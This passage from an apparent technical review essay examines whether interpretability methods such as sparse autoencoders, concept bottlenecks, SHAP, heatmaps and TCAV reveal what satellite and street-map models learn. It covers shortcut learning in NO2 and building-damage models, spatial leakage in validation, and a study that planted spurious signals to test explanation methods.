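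The second method takes its directions from words, using the 2,000 most frequent nouns in captions of satellite images. One location encoder already shared a space with text. For the others, the team trained text encoders to place words and locations in a shared space. An algorithm then approximated each embedding with a few words. The team compared the approximation with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

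The table gives each score first for random points on land and then for places where people take photographs.

| Encoder | Learned from | Sparse autoencoder, R² | Words, cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | Flickr photographs | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| SatCLIP | satellite images | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.46 |
| Climplicit | climate data | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| CSP-fMoW | detailed satellite images | not tested | 0.44 / 0.33 |

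For SatCLIP and Climplicit, the autoencoder recovered nearly everything, but a person has to name each of its entries by looking at the places that activate it. Some were easy to name, such as one for rainforest in the Amazon basin and one for Australian desert. One entry responded to both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, and another to wedding canopies and dancing. The team could make little sense of others, which responded to varied landscapes worldwide, so an R² of 0.96 does not mean that people understand 96% of the embedding.

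The words are already named features, but they recover much less of the embedding. Betti and colleagues describe the similarity as reasonable, given that the algorithm used only 8 to 15 words per place on average. Squaring a cosine similarity gives the share of an embedding's squared length that the approximation can capture, which for these scores is between about a tenth and a quarter. Part of the shortfall may be due to the imperfect match between words and locations in the shared space, so it does not prove that the uncaptured part cannot be named. The quality of the words also varied. GeoCLIP produced specific terms for Paris, but for Siberia it gave "tundra" along with words unrelated to geography. The words for CSP-fMoW were generally hard to relate to the places.

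For the third method, the team made heatmaps of images that matched the location embeddings. On satellite images of Paris, Amsterdam, New York and St. Louis, SatCLIP's heatmaps concentrated on road patterns such as roundabouts, the edges of rivers and ports, and large structures such as bridges and stadiums. An expert would recognise all of these, but they also have strong edges, so a comparison with an untrained network would help here, as it would have with MapLUR's heatmaps.

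All three methods describe what the embeddings encode. Betti and colleagues recognize that this leaves open what a prediction uses. For example, a poverty map might rely on infrastructure, which is easy to see from above, instead of on more meaningful signs of poverty. A decomposition that reconstructs the embeddings well may still not explain the predictions. If an embedding consists of two independent numbers with variances of 96 and 4, a decomposition that recovers only the first has an R² of 0.96, but it explains none of the predictions of a poverty model that uses only the second. A surrogate regression on the poverty model's outputs would reveal this.

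### Naming features through captions

*SatBLIP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns satellite images into captions before making a prediction. The team had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, describe images of rural areas in the United States, then trained a smaller model to write similar captions. They used the captions to predict a county's Social Vulnerability Index, which measures how badly a disaster would affect the people there.

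The captions are readable, but the prediction uses 512 numbers that another network computes from each caption. The team describes these numbers as "not directly interpretable". The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to find the ten most influential numbers. They then read the five captions most strongly associated with each number and noted which features came up most often. These included gable roofs, medium-sized houses, narrow streets, greenery and several cars.

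Much of that list may simply reflect the instructions to GPT-4o, which were to describe the type and condition of the roof, the size of the house, greenery, the yard and the road. These features would be common in any group of captions, whether or not they affected the prediction. A fairer test would compare how often each feature appears in the influential captions and in captions chosen at random. It would also be easy to edit the text, for example by changing "narrow street" to "wide street", and see whether the predicted vulnerability changes.

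### Building named features into the model

A researcher can ensure that known features account for a model's output by giving the final model only those features. Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues (2020) did this for 320 villages and neighbourhoods in Uganda in *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images*. They ran an object detector over a 10-by-10-kilometre area around each place and counted the objects it found in each of ten classes, such as trucks, buildings and passenger vehicles. A set of decision trees then predicted average household consumption from the ten counts.

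The predictions had a squared correlation of 0.539 with the survey data. The best earlier method, a network that had first learned to predict night-time lights, scored 0.41. A network that predicted consumption directly from a daytime image scored 0.04, but this is not evidence that learned features are worse than named ones, because the network received just one tile about 300 metres wide, while the counts came from 1,156 such tiles. The survey also shifts each location by up to 5 km to protect privacy, so the single tile often would not have shown the right village.

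A linear regression on the same counts reached 0.311. Most people could follow its ten coefficients, one per count, but hundreds of decision trees are harder, even when every input has a name. Ayush and colleagues therefore used SHAP to summarise the trees. The number of trucks had the most influence, and setting it to zero reduced accuracy more than removing any other count. The researchers suggest that places with many trucks have better road connections.

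A surrogate regression on the ten counts could in principle reproduce this model exactly, but it is uncertain what the counts measure. In ten Ugandan images that the team labelled by hand, the detector found about 45% of the trucks. On its original test images, it found 56% of them, and its average precision for trucks, a score that also penalises false detections, was 0.27 out of 1. For construction sites the score was close to zero. "Number of trucks" therefore means the number of things the detector labels as trucks, some of which may be containers, sheds or patches of bare ground. The predictions retained a squared correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 even when the team accepted very doubtful detections, so the counts may be informative partly because of the detector's errors.

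A feature can also have a large share of a prediction without making it much more accurate. *LUVR* (Yuan, Kerckhoffs and colleagues, 2025) reports that features from street photographs contributed 8% to 18% of the prediction in a land-use regression for Amsterdam but raised R² by at most 0.05. The model may give a shop detected in a photograph some of the weight it would otherwise give to commercial land, without gaining much new information. A feature's share of a prediction therefore depends on which other features are in the model.

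### When a named concept carries extra information

Ayush and colleagues trained their detector separately from the model that predicts consumption. A concept bottleneck model can learn both steps in one network. Its first part turns an image x into scores for named concepts, ĉ = g(x), and its second part predicts the answer from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Koh and colleagues introduced this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and compared ways of training it.

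The model computes every prediction from scores for concepts that an expert is meant to be able to read. But a score can also contain information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Suppose one concept is "main road", and the first part of the model gives a quiet main road a score of 0.80 and a busy one 0.90. Both scores mean that a main road is present, but if the second part multiplies the score by 100, the busy road's NO₂ estimate is 10 µg/m³ higher. An expert would conclude that the estimates depend on the presence of a main road, even though both images have one.

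Researchers call this information leakage. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In concept-task leakage, the scores contain information about the answer that no concept on the list represents, as in the road example. In interconcept leakage, the score for one concept contains information about another, so a "park" score might partly indicate whether there is a road. If leakage is strong enough, the concept layer becomes an ordinary hidden layer whose labels don't reliably describe its scores.

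Long lists of concepts make leakage easier. Bénard and colleagues cite a model that uses about 50 concepts for each of ten classes of everyday images, while other researchers recommend around five. A linear second part also makes leakage easier, because when the true relationship is curved, a linear model can compensate by giving weight to irrelevant concepts that are correlated with the relevant ones. The method from Bénard and colleagues uses a small number of curves instead of straight lines, and it outperformed comparable linear models, including at detecting objects in overhead images.

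Leakage can be measured if the true concept values are known. One test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), takes the concepts least related to the answer and compares how well a simple classifier predicts the answer from their true values and from the model's scores for them. For a pollution model, footpaths might be such a concept. If the model's footpath scores predicted NO₂ better than the true footpath values did, the scores would have to contain information about something other than footpaths.

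Other tests measure the extra information directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports such measurements for four designs, each from a single training run. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage, and two more flexible designs scored higher on both. The fourth scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to make the prediction.

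The same risk applies to concept models for satellite images. In *Aperture* (2026), a multimodal language model answers a yes-or-no question about each concept, and the probability of its answer becomes the concept's score. The method needs no training for the concepts and uses an image scale suited to each concept's real size. These probabilities are graded scores, like the 0.80 and 0.90 above, so they could carry extra information in the same way. Rounding every score to yes or no would leave little room for extra information, but would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

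Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for the parts of an image behind each concept score and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful. They used methods that explain a network after training, which can be unreliable. Editing the relevant part of the image to see whether the score changes would be a stronger test.

### Features nobody has named

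Even if nothing leaks, a strict bottleneck loses any information in the image that is missing from the list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that requiring a model to predict only from the concepts can make its predictions substantially worse. The Mexican results give a rough idea of how large this loss is. Land cover alone had an R² of 0.49, and adding the network's predictions raised it to 0.57, so the images contained useful information that was not in the land-cover classes.

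The list of features also determines what researchers can conclude. Trucks ranked as most important in Uganda, but that finding is about a model that had trucks on its list. Sarmadi and colleagues cite another study, in Bangladesh, that used different features and found distance to the nearest urban area and night-time light to be most important. Their own network for Tanzania still predicted wealth well, although it used images with 10-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show individual vehicles.

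Searching with words makes the list of features longer, but someone still has to think of what to search for. The detector in *LUVR* can look for any object described to it, including chimneys, but only once someone has thought to describe that object. The sparse autoencoders in the study by Betti and colleagues did not start from a list, and some of their most visually consistent entries responded to image faults in satellite pictures of Greenland. Nobody would have put those faults on a list of geographical concepts, yet a model could easily learn to rely on them.

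A compromise is to keep the named features and add a separate term for everything else:

estimate = s(named features) + r(pixels)

The researcher would fit s first and then train r on the errors s makes, with a penalty that keeps r small, because r could otherwise learn the roads again. Each estimate would then include r as a separate part, so no one would have to reconstruct it later. If an estimate of 47 µg/m³ consisted of 45 from named features and 2 from the pixels, an expert could check most of it. A split of 30 and 17 would make that street a good place to put a sampler.

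## When a recognised feature is itself a shortcut

A network could base its whole output on features that experts recognise and still be wrong, because a recognised feature can be a shortcut. This happens when the feature correlates with the intended signal in the dataset but not everywhere people will use the model. Premise 4, that a network relying only on recognised features is using the intended signal, fails in that case.

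### Shortcuts, proxies and causes

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass every ordinary test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the layout changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions of the shapes rather than the shapes themselves.

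Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. On any test that keeps the original layout and sizes, these rules give the same answers as the intended rule, which classifies by shape. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically. The table applies their scheme to a network that estimates NO₂ from maps, with rows added for proxies and causes.

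| What the network relies on | Training tiles | New tiles from the same source | Changed conditions | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | fails | fails | fails | the direction in which a footpath bends |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails | the outline of one building, memorised with its NO₂ value |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | the colour of main roads, if some of them lose their traffic |
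| Stable proxy | works | works | works | the colour of main roads, if all of them stay busy |
| Cause | works | works | works | exhaust from traffic |

The colour of main roads appears twice because it can be either a shortcut or a stable proxy, depending on where and when someone uses the model.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any feature that people decide is not relevant to the task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its output on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations come from the way people collected the data, for example if every picture of a waterbird has a photographer's signature and no other picture does. Others exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so a watery background would predict the label even in a perfect sample. The link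 between main roads and traffic also exists in the world, so collecting more tiles from London would not remove it.

A street map does not show traffic, so a network given only the map has to use proxies. Premise 4 therefore cannot be strictly true of MapLUR. In practice, it matters how widely and for how long those proxies correlate with traffic.

### A main road without traffic

Imagine a town with ten main roads, all busy, and ten quiet side streets. Annual mean NO₂ is 50 µg/m³ on every main road and 30 on every side street. A network trained on the town's map learns the rule

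estimate = 30 + 20 × main road,

where "main road" is 1 if the tile contains the main-road colour and 0 otherwise. Its R² is 1. Repainting a main road as a side street lowers the estimate by 20, and a surrogate regression on road class reproduces the outputs exactly. Premises 1 to 3 are all true, and any air pollution expert would approve of the feature.

The council then bans traffic from the High Street, and NO₂ there falls to 32. The map still shows a main road, so the network's estimate stays at 50, which is 18 too high. Repeating the checks would give the same results, because neither the network nor the map has changed. The error would also be hard to notice from the overall score, because R² is still 0.83 with one street out of 20 badly wrong.

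*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses a causal chain, A → B → C, to explain how a correlation can break even without a confounder. A predicts C well until someone intervenes on C. In the town, the chain is road class → traffic → NO₂, but the ban intervenes on traffic, the middle link. NO₂ still follows traffic, but traffic no longer follows road class, much as happened around Bank.

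A land-use regression built on road length would make the same mistake, so the problem is the feature, not how the model learned it. Adding daily traffic counts as an input would help either model. If OpenStreetMap's volunteers reclassified the High Street, its colour on the map would change and the estimate would probably fall, but the model would depend on how quickly they made that edit.

### Why training favours easy cues

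Even when an image shows the intended signal, a network may rely on something else, because the training error is the same whether a correct answer came from a relevant feature or a spurious one.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial datasets with two cues. One indicated the right label 90% of the time, while the other did so only 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the stronger cue more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so even more. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

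A simple calculation suggests one reason a network may learn a stronger cue and neglect a weaker one. If a cue enters the model with strength *a*, a step of plain gradient descent changes the cue's weight in proportion to *a*, and that change affects the output in proportion to *a* again. A cue four times as strong therefore has 16 times the effect early in training. Once the stronger cue has removed most of the error, little is left to make the network learn the weaker one.

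In images, a cue can be easy to extract because it covers many pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the classifier relied too heavily on its colour, even when the square's colour was more reliable. On a street map, a main road is a broad coloured band, while a bend or a crossing covers few pixels. MapLUR may therefore rely too heavily on road colour, although these experiments tested classifying images, not estimating a quantity.

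Models also tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. For example, the cars in a single satellite photograph are a poor guide to a year's traffic, so a network might do better on its training data by relying on road width, even though width is further from the cause.

### Damaged buildings on intact streets

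The strongest current evidence that networks use recognised features as shortcuts comes from building damage. Damage from an earthquake or a storm is usually clustered, because neighbouring buildings face similar forces and often share a type of construction. Specialists know this, and some recent models deliberately pass information between neighbouring buildings. But a damage map is meant to describe each building, so each prediction should be based on that building's own condition.

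*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues) tested nine models on xBD, a public collection of satellite images taken before and after 19 disasters. Its test set has 53,850 buildings, each labelled with one of four levels, from no damage to destroyed. The team grouped the buildings by how each compared with its neighbours (other buildings within about 30 metres) and scored the models separately on each group.

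| Building and its neighbours | Buildings | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage level | 43,056 | gave the right level to 94–96% |
| Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 | detected damage in 50–68% |
| Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 | called 57–78% intact |
| Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same level | 694 | gave the right level to 38–47% |

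All nine models were nearly perfect on buildings that matched their surroundings, but each missed between a third and a half of the isolated damaged buildings. The remaining 8,852 buildings had mixed neighbours or none.

An isolated damaged building might be harder to recognise, so Guo and colleagues also moved buildings. They copied a building and a narrow rim around it, pixel for pixel, onto empty ground in another image. The buildings around the new site were either all intact or all badly damaged. They moved 500 buildings in each direction and reported results for seven of the models, leaving out floods.

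Those models classified 73% to 87% of the intact buildings as damaged when the team placed them among damaged ones. When the team moved damaged buildings to an intact neighbourhood, the models classified only 11% to 23% of them as damaged. When the team removed the building and kept only its damaged surroundings, the models classified 56% to 89% of the empty sites as damaged.

The models' predictions changed with the neighbourhood each time, which is hard to explain unless the models rely on the neighbours. Pasting can leave visible traces that might have affected the predictions, but a trace that looked like damage would have raised the predicted damage in both neighbourhoods.

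The shortcut does not explain every missed building. The team trained another model on close crops that showed a building and almost nothing around it. Moving a building hardly affected this model, yet it missed 38% to 46% of the isolated destroyed buildings. That is six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings whose neighbours were also destroyed. Isolated damage is rare in the training data and may also look different, for example because less debris surrounds it.

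### How a high score can hide the problem

The three groups of buildings that differ from their neighbours make up only 3.6% of the test set, so raising a model's accuracy on them from 60% to 100% would increase its overall accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

A rule that copied the most common damage level among a building's neighbours, without looking at the building itself, would be right about all 43,056 buildings in the table's first row. That is 80% of the test set and 91% of the buildings that have neighbours. A real model has to read the neighbours' damage from the image, but the calculation shows how little accuracy a model would lose on this benchmark by judging the street instead of the building.

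The main score, macro-F1, gives each damage level equal weight and counts both missed cases and false alarms. It ranged only from 0.786 to 0.822 across the nine models. The model with the highest macro-F1, which had won an international competition, came fifth on the buildings whose damage level differed from their neighbours'.

Damaged buildings with mostly intact surroundings can be much more common in a real disaster than in xBD. Excluding floods, they make up 10% of damaged buildings in xBD, compared with 43% in İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the 2023 earthquakes. Gas explosions and missile strikes can also leave a single ruined building in an intact street, where a rescue team would most need the map to be right.

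### Why floods are an exception

xBD's labelling rules define flood damage partly by a building's surroundings. Water around a structure counts as minor damage, and a building surrounded by water or mud can count as major damage. A model that uses the ground next to a building to classify flood damage is therefore using evidence that is part of the label's definition.

The model trained on close crops scored 0.09 lower in macro-F1 on floods than a similar model whose images included the surroundings, but only 0.01 lower on other disasters. The surroundings are part of the intended signal in a flood but a shortcut after an earthquake. Whether a feature is the right one depends on the task, so a list of features that experts approve of cannot settle premise 4.

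### What the proposed remedy achieved

Guo and colleagues kept each existing model and added two small networks. One takes only the building as input. The other also takes the surroundings, but in half of its training examples the team swapped in the surroundings of another building from the same disaster, so that the surroundings no longer reliably predicted the label. For each damage level, the system multiplies the three models' probabilities, and it picks the level with the highest product.

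An invented example with two damage levels shows how this can outweigh the neighbourhood. The existing model gives "damaged" a probability of 0.2, the network that sees only the building gives 0.95, and the third gives 0.6. The product is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.114 for "damaged" and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.016 for "intact", so the system reports damage.

| Test, excluding floods | Existing models | With the remedy |
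|---|---|---|
| Intact buildings called damaged after a move among damaged ones | 73–87% | 27–44% |
| Damaged buildings still called damaged after a move among intact ones | 11–23% | 42–54% |

Macro-F1 on the full test set also rose slightly for all nine models, by 0.003 to 0.021. For floods, the system uses the existing model alone. The team added two ordinary networks to a simple baseline model to check whether the gain came merely from combining three models. Macro-F1 improved, but the score on buildings whose labels differed from their neighbours' barely changed.

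The improvement on real isolated damage was much smaller than the relocation tests suggest. With the remedy, the models detected 59% to 66% of isolated damaged buildings, and three of the nine detected slightly fewer than before. Most of the gain came from intact buildings that the models no longer misclassified as damaged. The remedy helped more in İslahiye, which was not in any model's training data. One model's detection rate for destroyed buildings there rose from 1% to 32%, and two others improved from about 31% to about 42%.

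Other researchers had earlier proposed a remedy, which was to train on artificial images with one damaged building pasted into an intact scene. Guo and colleagues found that a model trained this way detected 88% of the pasted buildings but did no better on real buildings whose condition differed from that of their neighbours. The model had apparently learned to recognise the pasted examples, which would be another shortcut.

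### When nearby places give away the answer

The damage models benefited from spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Spatial autocorrelation can also inflate the test scores of pollution and vegetation maps. If researchers split their data at random, most test points have a training point close by. A model that can infer a test point's approximate location can then predict the value it learned for the nearby training point.

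A model does not need coordinates to do this. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used 36 variables, including rainfall, temperature, slope and satellite measurements, to predict how much plant matter the forests of central Africa contain. Their reference data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees. The squared correlation between predictions and reference values was 0.53 with a random split, but fell to 0.14 when they kept whole clusters of neighbouring sites out of training.

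They also tested one site at a time after removing all training sites within a certain distance. At 50 km the squared correlation was about 0.15, and beyond 100 km it was practically zero. A model given only latitude and longitude did about as well as the one with 36 variables at every distance. The team then predicted each site's coordinates from the variables, with a typical error of about 25 km. Any forest ecologist would recognise rainfall and temperature as features, but this model seems to have used them mainly as a proxy for location.

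Ploton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a published world map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. The original model had 73 variables and an R² of 0.86, while a model with only coordinates reached 0.80. *Limitations of machine learning in a spatial context* describes the general mechanism in its abstract. If the coordinates can be worked out from the inputs, a model can reproduce any spatial pattern in its training data, even one unrelated to those inputs. The problem also affects image models, as Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, a study of convolutional networks.

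But keeping test points far from training points can make a score too low. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, extended a simulation by Wadoux and colleagues, who had argued against spatial splits. When training points were spread randomly across the area to be mapped, a random split estimated the error fairly and a spatial split overestimated it. When training points were clustered, the random split underestimated the error. For a completely new region, even the spatial split underestimated it. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend placing test points about as far from the training points as the locations where the model will be used.

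Validation has to match deployment in more than distance. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, mapped NO₂ across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. NO₂ is harder to predict in cities, so ordinary tests overstated the average error for Germany as a whole. Weighting the stations to represent the whole country typically lowered the estimated error by 15% to 35%. The weights were so uneven that the weighted estimate was only as informative as one from about 63 equally weighted stations.

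Some researchers report both random and spatial test results. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), for example, treats the two as bounds on the true performance. That is reasonable for a map of one valley, but performance in a new region could be worse than either result.

### How close MapLUR's test tiles are to its training tiles

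Steininger and colleagues chose tiles that do not overlap because a network might recognise a test location from a nearby training image. Such tiles can still lie side by side. The 4,500 tiles, each 80 metres square, cover 28.8 km², or about 64% of the 8.1 by 5.58 km rectangle they come from.

That leaves each tile an average of about 10,000 square metres, the area of a square 100 metres wide. If the tiles lay on an even grid, each would have eight neighbours, and on average more than five of them would be training tiles. Only about one test tile in 81 would have no training tile directly above, below or beside it. The real tiles are less regular, but most test tiles must have a training tile very close by.

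This could help the network because streets continue from one tile to the next. A main road one kilometre long might cross eight or more tiles, most of them used for training. If the network could recognise that road from its width and surrounding buildings, it could repeat the NO₂ level it had learned from the training tiles without having learned a general relationship between roads and pollution.

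Location is harder to infer from a street map than from climate data. Rainfall changes gradually over hundreds of kilometres, whereas neighbouring map tiles can look completely different, and the team had removed street names from its OpenStreetMap tiles. Any inflation of MapLUR's score is therefore likely to be much smaller than in the forest study, but nobody has measured it.

Steininger and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem is minor. They trained MapLUR on views of different widths, all centred on the same points. Wider views overlap, so if recognising a place helped the network, its accuracy should have improved as the views widened, but it did not.

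| Width of view (metres) | R² |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.626 |
| 80 | 0.673 |
| 100 | 0.637 |
| 200 | 0.618 |
| 500 | 0.597 |
| 1,000 | 0.390 |

Accuracy fell with each increase in the width of the view beyond 80 metres, and the team concluded that overlap was not a severe problem. The widest views are poor evidence for that conclusion, because every image had to fit into 224 by 224 pixels. In the 1,000-metre view, each pixel covers about 4.5 metres, so a road 10 metres wide is only about two pixels across. The network may have recognised more places but detected roads less well.

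The 200-metre view is more informative. The original map images had pixels about 0.75 metres wide, so if the team used the same zoom level throughout, fitting 200 metres into 224 pixels would have lost little detail. Two such views side by side, with centres 100 metres apart, share half their area. Yet R² was 0.618, lower than with the 80-metre view. This suggests that having the same ground in two images did little to help the network, though the wider view also shrinks the centre of the tile, which may have made the task harder.

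Even so, the experiment tests for overlap, not closeness. Two 80-metre tiles on the same road can have similar traffic, buildings and NO₂ without sharing any pixels. The score of 0.673 already includes the advantage from this similarity, and widening the view does not measure it.

Whether the score is misleading depends on its purpose. The random split is appropriate for testing how well the model fills in a map of central London from 3,000 scattered points. It may even be slightly too strict, since most of the rectangle's 113,680 cells are probably closer to a training point than the test points could be. But the argument from MapLUR's features is about what the network has learned, and Linnenbrink and colleagues note that models built for explanation probably need tests that require extrapolation.

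A stricter test would divide the rectangle into blocks about one kilometre wide, hold out one block at a time and remove training tiles within an increasing distance of it. Having fewer training tiles could also lower the score. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) controls for this by removing the same number of training sites at random. If MapLUR's R² fell to 0.45 with nearby tiles removed but only to 0.65 in the control, the tiles' closeness to the held-out block would account for most of the drop.

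The random forest should go through the same test, because its named features could reveal location more easily than MapLUR's tiles do. Four of its six inputs are distances to the nearest industrial site, primary road, traffic signal and motorway. Together, these could indicate a district of London, much as distances to a few known landmarks can fix a position on a map. If the forest relies on them to infer location, its R² would fall further than MapLUR's, and the network's lead of 0.011 would widen.

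## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

Guo and colleagues could show that damage models judge a building partly by its neighbours because they had thought of that possibility and knew what to move. Checks against known features work the same way. A researcher lists roads, land use and traffic signals and tests each one, so a cue missing from the list is never tested.

A positive result for a listed feature does not rule out such a cue. Suppose two networks estimate NO₂ from street maps:

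network A = 30 + 20 × main road

network B = 30 + 20 × main road + 8 × mark

"Mark" is 1 if the tile has a faint line in one corner, left by the software that drew it, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, the marked tiles happen to come from a more polluted district. Adding a main road raises both networks' estimates by 20 µg/m³, so both outputs depend on roads, but a change in the software will cause errors only in network B. A surrogate regression on road class would leave 8 µg/m³ unexplained on network B's marked tiles, but someone would still have to look at those tiles and notice the line. If the surrogate also included the distance to the nearest motorway, that feature might identify the polluted district well enough to hide the unexplained 8 µg/m³ completely.

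### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Testing whether explanations can expose an unsuspected cue requires models with a fault that the researchers know about and the user does not. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models for three tasks: assigning X-rays of children's hands to one of five stages of development, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog.

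The team added one of three signals to the training images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, every pre-puberty image got the tag, so a network could identify that group from the tag instead of the bones.

A network may not use a planted signal, so the team tested whether each one did. They took images that had no tag and that the network did not classify as pre-puberty, then added the tag. The network's score was the fraction of these images it now classified as pre-puberty. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal and are called faulty models below. Those that scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class counted as normal and are called sound models.

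The team could run this edited-input test only because they knew what to add. The test also limits the comparison to extreme cases. Networks that relied moderately on the tag would fall between the two thresholds, and their fault would presumably be harder to see.

### What the heatmaps showed

The team tested four attribution methods, including the plain gradient and the method behind MapLUR's heatmaps, guided backpropagation. They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

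They used the measure in three ways. The known-signal detection measure compares a faulty model's heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score means that a user who knows about the tag can confirm that the model relies on it. The "cause-for-concern" measure compares heatmaps from faulty and sound models on untagged images. Here a high score is bad, because a user who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps on tagged images, and a high score means that a sound model can look as if it relies on the tag. A variant compares the sound model's heatmap with the ideal one.

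The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and ideal heatmap (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound models, ordinary images (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Faulty and sound models, images with the signal (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
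| Sound model and ideal heatmap (low is good) | 0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

Guided backpropagation was the better method for confirming a known tag, scoring 0.81 against 0.65, but it was much worse at raising suspicion of an unknown one. It scored 0.75 on ordinary images, which means the faulty and sound models produced very similar heatmaps. A radiologist who checked the faulty model on untagged X-rays would therefore have little reason to suspect a problem.

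The gradient's similarity score of 0.37 on ordinary images is harder to interpret. This is weak similarity on the team's own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude, with good reason, that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. An untagged image has no tag to highlight, so the difference must lie elsewhere in the picture, and a user with only one model has nothing to compare its heatmap with. It would help to compare the heatmaps of two sound models that start from different random weights. If they also scored about 0.37, the difference would have nothing to do with the tag.

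The last row of the table suggests that heatmaps are unreliable even for confirming a known tag. Sound models ignored the tag when classifying, but their heatmaps still highlighted it, with scores of 0.56 and 0.61. For the dog breeds, the sound models' gradient heatmaps matched the ideal slightly better than the faulty models' did (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag was therefore poor evidence that a model relied on it, and the same may be true of a bright main road in one of MapLUR's heatmaps.

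The heatmaps failed to reveal the blur shortcut even when the team knew about it. Blur has no outline and covers the whole background, so a heatmap has no object to highlight.

### When the legitimate features look normal

The part of the study most relevant to roads and land use tested TCAV, a method that uses named concepts instead of pixels. The researcher uses example images of a concept, such as a wrist, to train a probe to recognise it from the network's internal numbers. This gives a direction that represents "wrist". The researcher then calculates how much moving the numbers in that direction changes the score for a class, such as pre-puberty.

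For the hand X-rays, the team chose six concepts that a radiologist would inspect: three sets of finger joints, the wrist, and the two bones of the forearm. They ranked the concepts by importance in sound and faulty models and found no statistically significant difference between the rankings for any of the three planted signals. A radiologist checking whether a model responded to the right bones would have seen much the same result for a sound model as for one that the hospital tag could fool more than 85% of the time.

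Four of the five age groups never had the tag during training, so the network still had to learn about bones to tell those groups apart. The tag was an extra cue that overrode the bones when it was present. MapLUR could likewise have learned a sensible response to roads and also a response to something else.

Finding no significant difference does not prove that the rankings were identical, and another statistical test might have detected a smaller shift. TCAV did better when the team added the planted signal to the list of concepts. It then detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

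Even a positive TCAV result must be interpreted carefully. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that a probe can recognise examples of a concept accurately while relying on something that merely accompanies it. For example, a "main road" direction learned from London tiles might partly represent the shops and large buildings beside main roads.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that builds its own list of concepts by cutting images into segments. The method gave the tag its own segment in only 25% of the examples they tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

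### How 200 people used the explanations

Similarity scores don't measure what a person would notice, so the team also recruited 200 people to judge models that recognised dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team told only some participants in advance that a model might rely on a spurious signal. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

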